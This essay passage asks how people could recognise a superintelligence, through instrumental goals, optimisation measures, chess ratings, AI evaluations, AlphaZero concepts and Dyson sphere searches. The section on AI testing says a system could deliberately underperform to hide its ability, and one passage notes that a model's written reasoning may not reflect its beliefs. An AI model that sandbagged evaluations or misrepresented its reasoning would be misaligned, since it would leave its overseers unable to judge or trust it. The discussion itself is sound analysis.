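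Instrumental goals make an agent easier to recognise. In the last section's example, only one of 1.6 million possible goals fitted the behaviour, so it carried a tiny share of the weight. If half of the 1.6 million goals would lead an agent to collect energy, an agent whose goal is unknown is still half as likely to collect energy as one known to have such a goal. But those 800,000 goals all predict the behaviour equally well, so an observer who sees it learns almost nothing about which of them the mind has.

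Collecting energy is weak evidence of a mind, because forests and fires do it too. To infer a mind, an observer would need to see the system get energy in ways that no known simple mechanism would produce, such as switching to an unfamiliar source before the old one ran out.

A particular superintelligence might not seek these things, and Bostrom himself gives several exceptions. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. A software mind that can copy itself may not care whether any one copy survives. A mind that can't easily reach and use distant resources may find them not worth the effort, and one that arrives late may find them already taken. A superintelligence might also have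 promised not to develop some technology.

Bostrom argues that even a mind with a modest final goal might keep finding uses for more resources. A mind that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check the count again and again. As long as checking used up nothing it cared about, it would never have a reason to stop. The argument depends on the mind trying to make success as probable as possible, however small the improvement. A mind satisfied with being 99 percent sure would soon finish. A mind that wanted to leave the universe as it found it would have a reason to take as little as possible, although it might still want some means of stopping others from changing it.

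The argument is about what would be useful for a wide range of possible goals, but nobody knows how common those goals are among the minds that actually exist. It also assumes a competent planner. If we can't rule out the incompetent destroyer, a mind that gathers energy might be trying to use up its supply and failing.

Even where the argument applies, the behaviour may be hard to recognise. Bostrom stresses that a superintelligence could pursue familiar instrumental goals in ways that would not occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physics. An observer who correctly inferred that it wanted energy might still not know what to look for.

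### Ends for which people have no concept

So far the true goal has been hard to pick from the list, but perhaps nobody could have listed it. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this possibility through seven short memoirs by humans who somehow work for ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, but they never study disease, so they can do nothing when the ants start dying. In the second, they find killing anteaters so satisfying that they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release each animal beside a colony so that they can spear it.

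An ant that saw only the spearing could reasonably conclude that humans protect ants. More observation would not correct the mistake, because an ant cannot form the idea of a farm. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and decides to send some of the ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

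Conitzer's main concern is how people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions, but his ants would have the same trouble inferring what humans wanted. Adding strange goals to the list, as suggested in the last section, would not help them, because ants could presumably think only of goals about things like food, nests and enemies.

The gap between a superintelligence and us may be smaller than the one between us and ants. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that people, with language, culture and some help from AI, can keep extending what they understand, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important would remain out of reach. His example is quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century. Even without that intuition, physicists can use mathematics, which ants lack, to make extremely accurate predictions about quantum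 systems.

Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that we could know all the objective facts about a bat and still not know what its experience is like. This limit hardly prevents us from inferring goals, since biologists can tell that a bat is chasing a moth without knowing what the chase feels like to the bat.

Colin McGinn proposed in 1989 that a mind can form only certain kinds of concept, so it may never be able to understand some features of the world, just as a monkey cannot understand electrons. He thought this limit prevented humans from understanding the link between brain and consciousness, although he saw nothing supernatural in that link. A superintelligence could have a definite goal that depends on a feature of the world we cannot conceive of. But it is hard to tell when McGinn's limit applies, because a problem that people can never solve looks the same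 as one they haven't solved yet.

### Finding a state without knowing what it means

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) opens with Lem's *Solaris* and applies this question to large language models. It suggests that a model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, which it calls "xeno-representations". Researchers could find where such a distinction occurs in the model, measure when it is active, and change it to see what the model then does, without being able to say what the distinction means.

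One imaginary example is an internal feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that leads the listener to expect a different ending, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. People might call all three broken expectations, but the feature might follow a more exact pattern than that phrase describes.

To find real examples, Pierucci and colleagues would look for an internal pattern that recurs across many contexts. They would then alter it and compare the effect with the effects of equally large random changes, to check that they were not just disrupting the model. A pattern would be a candidate if its effects were stable but attempts to describe its meaning kept failing or produced conflicting answers.

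One of their arguments for the possibility is mathematical. Ten switches that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states between them. Each way of sorting those states into two groups, "in" and "out", is a possible distinction, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most about one distinction in 17 million has a description that short. If a system had infinitely many states, some distinctions would have no finite description.

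This shows that most possible distinctions are very hard to describe, but not whether a model uses any of them. The same argument would apply to a vending machine with ten switches. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether trained models use ones that humans cannot interpret.

They report no such experiment, and the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea. One group found a pattern inside a model that was linked to refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. Another group found that models represent the days of the week in a circle and use the circle in calculations. These experiments show that people can find and manipulate a model's internal states, but both involve concepts that people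 already have.

The closest evidence for meanings that people cannot read comes from programs trained to cooperate. Some have completed a task almost perfectly using codes they developed themselves, which people find hard to interpret. But a code can be hard to read without containing any new ideas, just as a cipher can hide an ordinary message.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly find familiar concepts because they mostly look for them. Such a bias would weaken the lack of examples as evidence against xeno-representations, but it wouldn't be evidence for them. Even a convincing candidate might just be a concept that people could learn once it had a name. People had no concept of entropy until the nineteenth century, and now students learn it. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so much of what they represent should be familiar. An extraterrestrial mind would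 have no such connection to our concepts.

A mind that spoke our language could try to explain what it wanted. If it relied on a distinction we lacked, it might only be able to tell us what the distinction resembled and what effects it had. Even an explanation we understood might be unreliable. Pierucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's investigation of a Claude model that kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

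Although nobody could look inside a distant superintelligence, an observer might still identify one of its goals. Suppose some combination of temperature, brightness and chemical composition kept returning to the same value after every disturbance, by a different route each time. The observer could write down the formula for that combination and predict what the mind would restore after the next disturbance, without knowing why it mattered. This would work only if the goal affected something people can measure.

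## Recognising greater ability without understanding it

A beginner who loses every game to a chess grandmaster knows that the grandmaster is better, without understanding what most of the moves were for. People might recognise a superintelligence in the same way, by what it achieves, without needing to share its concepts or follow its plans. But they would need to be able to tell when it had succeeded, and even then they might have little idea how far ahead of them it was.

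### Predicting the result but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he thought most important, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He recalls in *True Names and Other Dangers* that when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell wrote back, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to work out everything the character would think of.

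Vingean uncertainty, named after Vernor Vinge, means being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being confident of their result. The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play at least as well by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known its moves in advance. They did know that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would usually succeed.

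Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no idea which is best, each might get 5 percent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the spectator's probabilities. On every turn, the spectator would assign the same probabilities to either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

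A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose a player faces ten positions, and in each one only one of three possible moves avoids losing. The spectator can't tell which move that is, so they give each a probability of one third, whoever is playing. A player that always finds the right move will survive all ten positions, while RandomBlue has a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, of doing so. Deep Blue does better because its choice depends on which move is good, which the spectator has not worked out. A spectator with unlimited time to calculate would put all the probability on the right move, and RandomBlue would then play perfectly too.

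If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad to a spectator, the move is probably better than it looks, because Deep Blue rated it above all the alternatives. The spectator should still think the move is bad if RandomBlue makes it.

Unpredictable moves alone are therefore no sign of ability, since RandomBlue is exactly as hard to predict as Deep Blue. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, adds that a system less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to think of. Many stories about programs that found bizarre solutions seem to be examples of this. The spectator has good evidence of ability only when hard-to-predict moves keep leading to the same result. Ten survivals in a row favour a player who always finds the right move over RandomBlue by 59,049 to 1.

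In a simple enough game, even this evidence is unavailable. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw every game of noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better against them than a bright child. Arbital allows for one exception, that the superintelligence might act outside the game by paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

The spectator can also see who wins at chess, whereas someone watching an unfamiliar mind may not know what winning would look like. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lack the physics to see why it works. A working air conditioner would be more convincing, because anyone can feel that a room is cold. If a superintelligence produced something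 as easy to check as a cold room, people could recognise its success without understanding its methods. They would have much more trouble with a plan still in progress, or with a result they did not know to look for.

### A machine with no known purpose

We may be able to recognise that parts of what a mind builds are good at something, even when we don't know what the mind is trying to achieve. In the blog post *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines finding a complicated machine on another planet and having no idea what it is for. The visitor might notice pipes made of a metal hard enough to keep their shape, and cables made of a superconductor, which carries electric current without losing energy. Nearly any mind would want energy as a means to its other goals, so the visitor can tell that the cables are good without knowing where the current goes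 or why.

This is better than having to guess the final goal, but it doesn't establish that the maker had a mind, because natural selection also produces efficient parts. The superconducting cable is stronger evidence than the pipes because no known organism makes one, but the organisms on that planet would be unknown to us.

Judging how intelligent the makers were is harder still. If the cable worked at temperatures where no human-made superconductor works, they would evidently be ahead of us in at least one branch of engineering. But they might be far more intelligent than us, or they might have worked on the problem for ten thousand years longer. Modern engineers build better bridges than the Romans did, and nobody thinks this is because they have better brains. To tell ability from accumulated knowledge, the visitor would need to know how long the makers took and how many times they failed,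 or watch them deal with a problem that was new to them.

The visitor also has to know enough physics to recognise the cable. A visitor from the eleventh century would see a heavy, dull-coloured rope. The machine in Yudkowsky's example is recognisable partly because its makers had the same problems as human engineers and solved them in a way those engineers can appreciate. If they had used undiscovered physics, as Bostrom suggests a superintelligence might, a modern visitor could fail to recognise the best parts of the machine.

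### How improbable a success is

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to put a number on success. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he starts with all the possible outcomes and the order in which the mind prefers them. One then counts how many outcomes the mind would rank at least as high as the one that actually happened:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number ranked at least as high as the actual one)

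Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation power is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

This version treats all outcomes as equally likely to begin with, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a probability:

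optimisation power = log₂(1 ÷ chance of an outcome at least this good without the mind's intervention)

The observer has to know what would have happened without the intelligence's intervention. The scientists in *Solaris* could see that the ocean's control of the planet's orbit was remarkable only because they could calculate where the planet would otherwise have gone. For many of the things a superintelligence might do, nobody could make that calculation.

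Both versions also require knowing the mind's order of preference. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a coin tossed 30 times. There are about 1.07 billion possible sequences, and the result looks random. But if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence, the result would have shown 30 bits of optimisation power. The same is true of every other sequence, so an observer who chooses the preference after seeing the outcome can make any outcome look like the work of a powerful optimiser.

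Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to guess what the mind wants, some to estimate how capable it is, and the rest to test whether these guesses predict anything. If the next 30 tosses repeated the first 30, the observer would have predicted the sequence in advance, and luck would be a very poor explanation. The observer would still have to rule out a simple mechanism, such as a machine that plays back a recording. Instrumental goals can also help the observer work out the mind's preference ordering. If the visitor to the alien machine assumes only that its makers prefer to waste less energy, and one in a million available materials wastes as little as the cable does, the choice of material already shows 19.9 bits of optimisation.

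Another difficulty is that the formula gives the chance of getting an outcome at least this good by luck. How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual outcome was under each hypothesis. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the two can conflict. If every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though luck would produce a result that good less than once in a thousand tries.

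Suppose there are a million equally likely outcomes and the actual one ranks 1,000th. Luck would do at least this well once in a thousand times, so the result scores about 10 bits. Now suppose a very capable mind gets one of the ten best outcomes 99.99 percent of the time, and otherwise gets any of the rest with equal probability. It would produce the 1,000th-best outcome about once in ten billion times, while luck would produce it once in a million. The result therefore favours luck over this mind by about 10,000 to 1. A fairly good outcome is not necessarily a sign of a superintelligence, if a superintelligence that cared about the outcome would have achieved a much better one.

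The number is also a poor measure of how hard the mind had to think. Readers of the two posts raised several cases. Suppose someone has two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first shows vastly more optimisation power, though both are equally easy to press. A taco is also easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same meal can represent very different amounts of optimisation. An economist might object that rich and powerful people often achieve improbable things, and one reader asked what distinguishes the measure from wealth and power. Yudkowsky agreed that optimisation power in a single field differs from intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimisation across many fields.

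In the same post, Yudkowsky describes another mistake human observers make. They are impressed by solutions that would take them some effort and hardly notice those that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. A superintelligence would presumably find many things obvious that we do not, so its most routine work might impress us most, and we might not recognise which problem it found difficult.

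### When the gap is too large to measure

Chess players have an unusually good measure of ability, because every game has a clear result and the players agree about the goal. Even so, a weak player can't use it to find out how strong a much stronger player is. The usual rating system predicts a weaker player's average score per game from the difference *D* between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

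A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The weaker player can be expected to score 1 point in 101 games at a rating difference of 800, and 1 point in 10,001 games at a difference of 1,600.

Leaving draws aside, someone who plays ten games against an opponent rated 800 points higher has about a 90 percent chance of losing all of them. Against an opponent rated 1,600 points higher, the chance is 99.9 percent. Ten straight losses are therefore almost no evidence of the larger gap, favouring it by only about 1.1 to 1. After 300 straight losses, the evidence would favour it by about 19 to 1. Distinguishing a gap of 1,600 points from one of 2,400 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 games, because each further 800 points makes the weaker player's wins about a hundred times rarer.

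A weak chess player can learn more about a much stronger opponent by asking for a handicap, such as having the opponent start without a queen or move almost instantly. If the games become close, the size of the handicap gives some idea of the gap in ability. Players of intermediate strength can also help. The strongest program in the world plays slightly weaker programs, which play still weaker ones, down to a level at which people can compete, so people can learn roughly how good it is without playing it themselves. Earlier AI systems might provide some of these intermediate steps for a superintelligence that people had built, but there would probably be none for an extraterrestrial one.

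Tests of AI systems already run into this limit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, gives systems tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do them. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had just added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it could only put at 16 hours or more. In June it said its figures for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust.

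Testers need many tasks that a system fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR can write longer tasks, but it then has to find people who will spend weeks on each one. Task length is based on how long a person would take, so it is undefined for a task that no person could do. The measure could show that a system had surpassed the best human professionals at a certain kind of work, but after that it would become less and less useful for showing how far ahead the system was.

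A test also measures only what the system does. Someone who passes without luck or cheating can do at least that much, but someone who fails may have been bored or had other goals. The language models that Everitt and colleagues studied often performed below their ability, though nobody suspected them of deceit. A system that deliberately underperformed could control exactly how weak it appeared. A chess player who deliberately lost one game in every 101 would appear to be 800 rating points stronger than the opponent, however much stronger it really was. The result of any such test is therefore a lower bound on ability, and a superintelligence could make that bound as low as it liked.

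### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It soon played better than any person, and people knew this from its results long before they could explain its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues investigated whether some of its ability rested on ideas that human players did not have, and whether players could learn them. A later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025.

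AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction through the space of such lists, so that a position can have more or less of it. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero chose and a worse one that it considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction *v* for which

*v* · (position in the chosen line) ≥ *v* · (position in the rejected line)

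at each step. The product on each side measures how much of the concept a position has. Whatever the direction represents, AlphaZero's preferred play has more of it.

A direction found in this way might be meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered the candidates. They tried to teach each concept to a weaker version of the program by training it on example positions, then checked whether it made better choices in new ones. They also tested whether each concept was new by comparing how well they could reconstruct it from AlphaZero's games and from human games. If the reconstruction from human games was worse, people had presumably not been using the concept.

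Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied the moves that AlphaZero preferred in such puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first ones, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, though they failed to learn one of the concepts.

The study had only four participants, and all of them went through the same phases, so some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. An answer to a puzzle also counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable because AlphaZero wins so reliably, but it means the grandmasters were learning to agree with a player they already had other reasons to consider superior.

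Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that a weaker program could not learn, so their results cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. This limits what we can infer from the study about a superintelligence. The study does show that some ideas are new to human experts but within their reach, which counts against assuming that we could never understand anything a more capable mind knows. These concepts are also a real, though modest, analogue of the hypothetical "xeno-representations" of the last section, since the researchers located them by their effect on play before anyone could say what they meant.

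However, the conditions were very favourable. The researchers could read AlphaZero's internal numbers, run it as often as they wanted and train copies of it. The grandmasters already knew the rules, the goal and most of the ideas. An observer of an unfamiliar mind might have none of these advantages. At best, they would be like someone trying to learn chess from a few games between strong players without knowing it is a game.

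### Whether one test could detect every superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that there is a mathematical limit on recognising a more capable mind. Most of their article is about whether people could guarantee that a superintelligence would do no harm, but they add that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". A Max Planck Society press release about the article, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented this as something the researchers had shown.

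Alfonseca and colleagues base their argument on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can read a program's code and correctly determine, in a finite time and for every program, whether it has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues treat displaying superintelligence as one of these properties.

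The proof is short and can be adapted to this case. Suppose a checker could read any program and determine whether it behaves like a superintelligence. Given a program S that does, and any other program P, we could write a third program that runs P without showing its output and then, if P finishes, runs S. The third program would behave like S if P finishes and output nothing if P runs for ever. The checker's result for the third program would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

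Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that Rice's theorem covers less than Alfonseca and colleagues suppose. It applies only to properties that depend entirely on which output follows which input, not to those that depend on how a program is built or how it runs. For example, some machines have ten internal states and others don't, but anyone can check whether a given machine does by counting them.

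Fox thinks intelligence is probably one of these other properties, because it depends on speed. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that gives the same answers but takes a year over each. People would be reluctant to call it intelligent, even if its answers were impressive. In the proof above, P might run for a billion years before S starts. If a superintelligence has to respond within some time limit, the third program might not be one even if P eventually stops, so we could no longer tell from the checker's verdict whether P stops.

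The claim about speed is a conjecture, as Fox says. He requires only some computable time limit for inputs of each length, and that limit can be long enough to allow for a planet-sized mind that thinks slowly. His point is easiest to accept for Bostrom's speed superintelligence, because a checker that compared inputs with outputs and ignored time could not tell it from a human mind.

Fox thinks the question of whether a general test for intelligence is possible will remain open until somebody defines intelligence precisely enough to settle it. A property can fall outside Rice's theorem even though no method can check it in every case. He shows this with the property of being a machine that has a given number of states and always finishes.

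Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right that there is no such test, it would still be possible to recognise a particular superintelligence. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, compares the problem to one in mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, nobody can predict what every program will do, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

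Alfonseca and colleagues try to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program at all, so that judging it would mean judging every program. CSER answers that its designers could build it not to run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with paper, pencil and enough patience could in principle carry out any program, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle. The same reply applies to recognising ability. Schools can find out which pupils are good at algebra, even though any of them could spend the examination carrying out a computation that never ends.

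The theorem rules out a detector that could scan all the world's software without ever making a mistake. Fox argues that any physical machine faces the same limits on what it can compute, so a superintelligence would have no such detector either. But observers who work with likelihood ratios expect to be wrong some of the time. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that approximate methods could judge whether a machine is harmful with a small rate of error, and there seems to be no reason such methods could not also judge ability.

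Most of the observers considered here would have a record of what something had done, and perhaps the chance to set it a few problems, but no code to read. A test with a fixed number of tasks and a time limit always ends, even if the program being tested would run forever without the limit. Someone who wants to know whether a program plays chess better than the world champion, for example, can have the two play a match.

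## Physical traces, and activity that looks like nature

All the tests described so far need some trace of the mind's activity to reach the observer. Even Legg and Hutter's agent that never acts on the world must use energy to think if it is a physical mind, and that energy must go somewhere. Astronomers look for "technosignatures", observable physical effects of technology such as radio signals or excess infrared light from waste heat. Of these, waste heat depends least on what a mind wants.

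### The heat of thinking

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit of memory. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the number of possible states at least doubles somewhere else, and the usual way to achieve that is to heat the surroundings. The minimum is

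heat per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive the limit from the second law and the conservation of energy, so better engineering alone cannot beat it.

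Landauer's limit is very low. At room temperature, a mind running on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, could erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Nobody knows how many erasures a superintelligence would need, so the limit doesn't rule out one that gives off no more heat than a light bulb.

Heat is therefore a useful clue only to a mind that uses a great deal of energy. Many minds would have reason to use that much if Bostrom is right that energy helps with nearly any goal. Most of the energy would end up as heat, whatever the mind did with it. The mind would have to give off heat as fast as it collected energy, unless it kept storing more or sent some away in another form, such as radio waves. Efficient machines would let it do more with each joule, but it would still have to get rid of that joule.

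### A shell round the Sun

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for stars surrounded by structures that collect their light. A "Dyson sphere" need not be solid, and most astronomers imagine a swarm of satellites. The simplest case to calculate is a complete shell round the Sun at Earth's distance, where 1,361 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre. The shell's inner face only radiates onto other parts of the shell, so each square metre has to send 1,361 watts outwards. A perfect radiator gives off *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so

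*T* = (1,361 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 394 kelvin

or about 121 °C. The wavelength at which a radiator is brightest, in micrometres, is 2,898 divided by its temperature, which here gives about 7.4. The Sun is brightest near 0.5 micrometres. A distant astronomer would see no visible star, only an infrared source giving off as much power as the Sun does.

A partial swarm would also stand out in the infrared. If it caught 1 percent of the Sun's light, it would be about five times brighter than the Sun at 12 micrometres, because the Sun gives off so little of its energy at that wavelength. The Sun itself would look only 1 percent dimmer, which is easy to miss.

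A larger shell would be cooler and harder to find. It would also allow more erasures per joule, since Landauer's limit falls with temperature. But halving the temperature takes a shell with four times the radius and 16 times the area. The same material could enclose 16 stars at the original distance, which would allow 16 times as many erasures instead of twice as many. If material is scarcer than stars, hot shells are the better use of it. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) gives a fuller analysis and similarly finds that small, very hot spheres generally make the best use of mass. It also finds that nesting shells so that each runs on the heat of the one inside gains little or nothing. A shell round the Sun would need a radius of about a third of a light year to get close to 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that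 fills space.

### Searching among stars

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) used data from the Gaia and WISE satellites and the 2MASS sky survey to search about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly a thousand light years, for excess infrared light. Seven stars passed every filter, all of them M dwarfs, which are small, cool and very common. The Dyson spheres that best fit the light from these stars would be at 100 to 275 kelvin and would catch 7 to 17 percent of the starlight.

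Dust can also absorb starlight and give it off as infrared, and young stars often have a lot of dust around them. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the seven stars and three weaker candidates more closely. They found ordinary, mature M dwarfs, with no sign of the gas that falls onto young stars. If the infrared light came from these stars, this finding made it harder to explain.

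The excess infrared might come from something behind the stars. At the wavelengths where it appeared, WISE blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some distant galaxies are so full of dust that they are bright in the infrared and almost invisible otherwise. If one lies almost directly behind a star, the pair can look like a single star with a Dyson sphere. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, traced the radio emission near candidate G to an active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star.

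Ren, Garrett and colleagues checked the other nine using existing images (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, 2026). If a star and a hidden galaxy both contribute light, the centre of the blurred infrared image should be slightly offset from the star. The team found strong signs of contamination for candidates B and C, suggestive signs for A, marginal signs for E, F, H and J, and no obvious signs for D and I.

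The James Webb Space Telescope then took much sharper images of D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, report a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere of the expected temperature would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small to appear separate from its star. Wherever the astronomers could separate the star's light from the galaxy's, the starlight looked normal. Candidate D had shown no obvious contamination in the older images, so the lack of obvious contamination in candidate I's is only weak evidence that its excess is real.

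The original team had considered background galaxies and thought these could explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star was about 1.2 in 100,000. For the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, that gives two or three coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy was adding its light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences. That figure is too high, because other filters would have removed many of them, but the estimate clearly depends heavily on which group of stars it starts from.

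It is still uncertain whether such galaxies explain every candidate. Seven coincidences would require at least one such galaxy in every two square degrees of sky, and surveys of the brightest kind have found about one in every 30 square degrees. But the galaxies needed here are fainter, and fainter galaxies are usually more common. Zackrisson and colleagues think it entirely possible that they account for all seven. Dyson spheres must be rare, if they exist at all, so even a coincidence that happens to one star in a million is a serious rival explanation.

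### Searching among galaxies

A mind that spread from star to star might change the appearance of a whole galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith et al., 2015) reports a search for unusually strong infrared light from about 100,000 galaxies that WISE had photographed. The survey, G-HAT, found no clear case of alien waste heat. But some natural galaxies are so dusty that the search could rule out only civilisations using more than about 50 to 80 percent of their galaxy's starlight.

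In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) considered a more extreme case, in which a screen only slightly warmer than the background radiation hides an entire galaxy. He found none in a catalogue from the Planck satellite, in a search that covered roughly three million galaxies. This result does not apply to galaxies that are only partly covered or have warmer screens.

The newest search examines fewer galaxies in much more detail. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies, using measurements at up to 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm has to take its energy from starlight, so the extra infrared light should match a loss of visible and ultraviolet light. Dust between the stars also reddens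 the light from glowing gas, but swarms close around the stars would not.

To find out what they could detect, the researchers added simulated swarms to the data, making 11 versions of each galaxy, including one with no swarm. They could detect swarms catching as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars, but only those catching about 20 percent or more in spiral galaxies, which are dustier. They could explain the light from all 129 real galaxies without a swarm. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms catching a quarter of their starlight. Even a perfect search of 129 galaxies could only lower that limit to about 2.3 percent, because if 2.3 percent of galaxies had such swarms, a random sample of 129 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time.

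Black holes are the main source of confusion, because they can heat the dust around them to the temperatures expected of a swarm. When Curtis and colleagues included a swarm in their model of the galaxy M77, the model assigned 18 percent of the starlight to it. When they left out the centre, where the black hole is, the figure fell to about 10 percent, with a wide margin of error. Even then, some of the black hole's light still leaked into the rest of the image. A swarm spread through the galaxy should instead produce infrared light wherever there are stars.

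These searches can detect only energy use on an enormous scale. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, pointing the same instruments at the Sun's neighbourhood. A complete Dyson sphere round the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. Humanity would become clearly visible only after enclosing the equivalent of every star within 5 to 10 parsecs. So far we have put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into space, which catch about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's output. A superintelligence could use a billion times as much power, and such a survey still could not detect it.

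### Thinking with less heat

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasures. If it adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the answer, 5, it loses information, because 1 and 4 would have given the same answer. If it also keeps the 2, it can work backwards to the 3. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly in this way. The machine saves enough intermediate results to retrace its steps, copies out the answer, then runs backwards until its working memory is blank again.

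A reversible computer still has to correct errors, and each correction leaves unwanted information that it must eventually erase. But if only one step in a billion erased a bit, the minimum heat per step would be a billion times lower than for a computer that erased a bit at every step. A mind with a limited amount to think about could therefore be very hard to detect. A mind that wanted to think as much as possible would more likely use the saved energy to think more, and would then give off as much heat as before.

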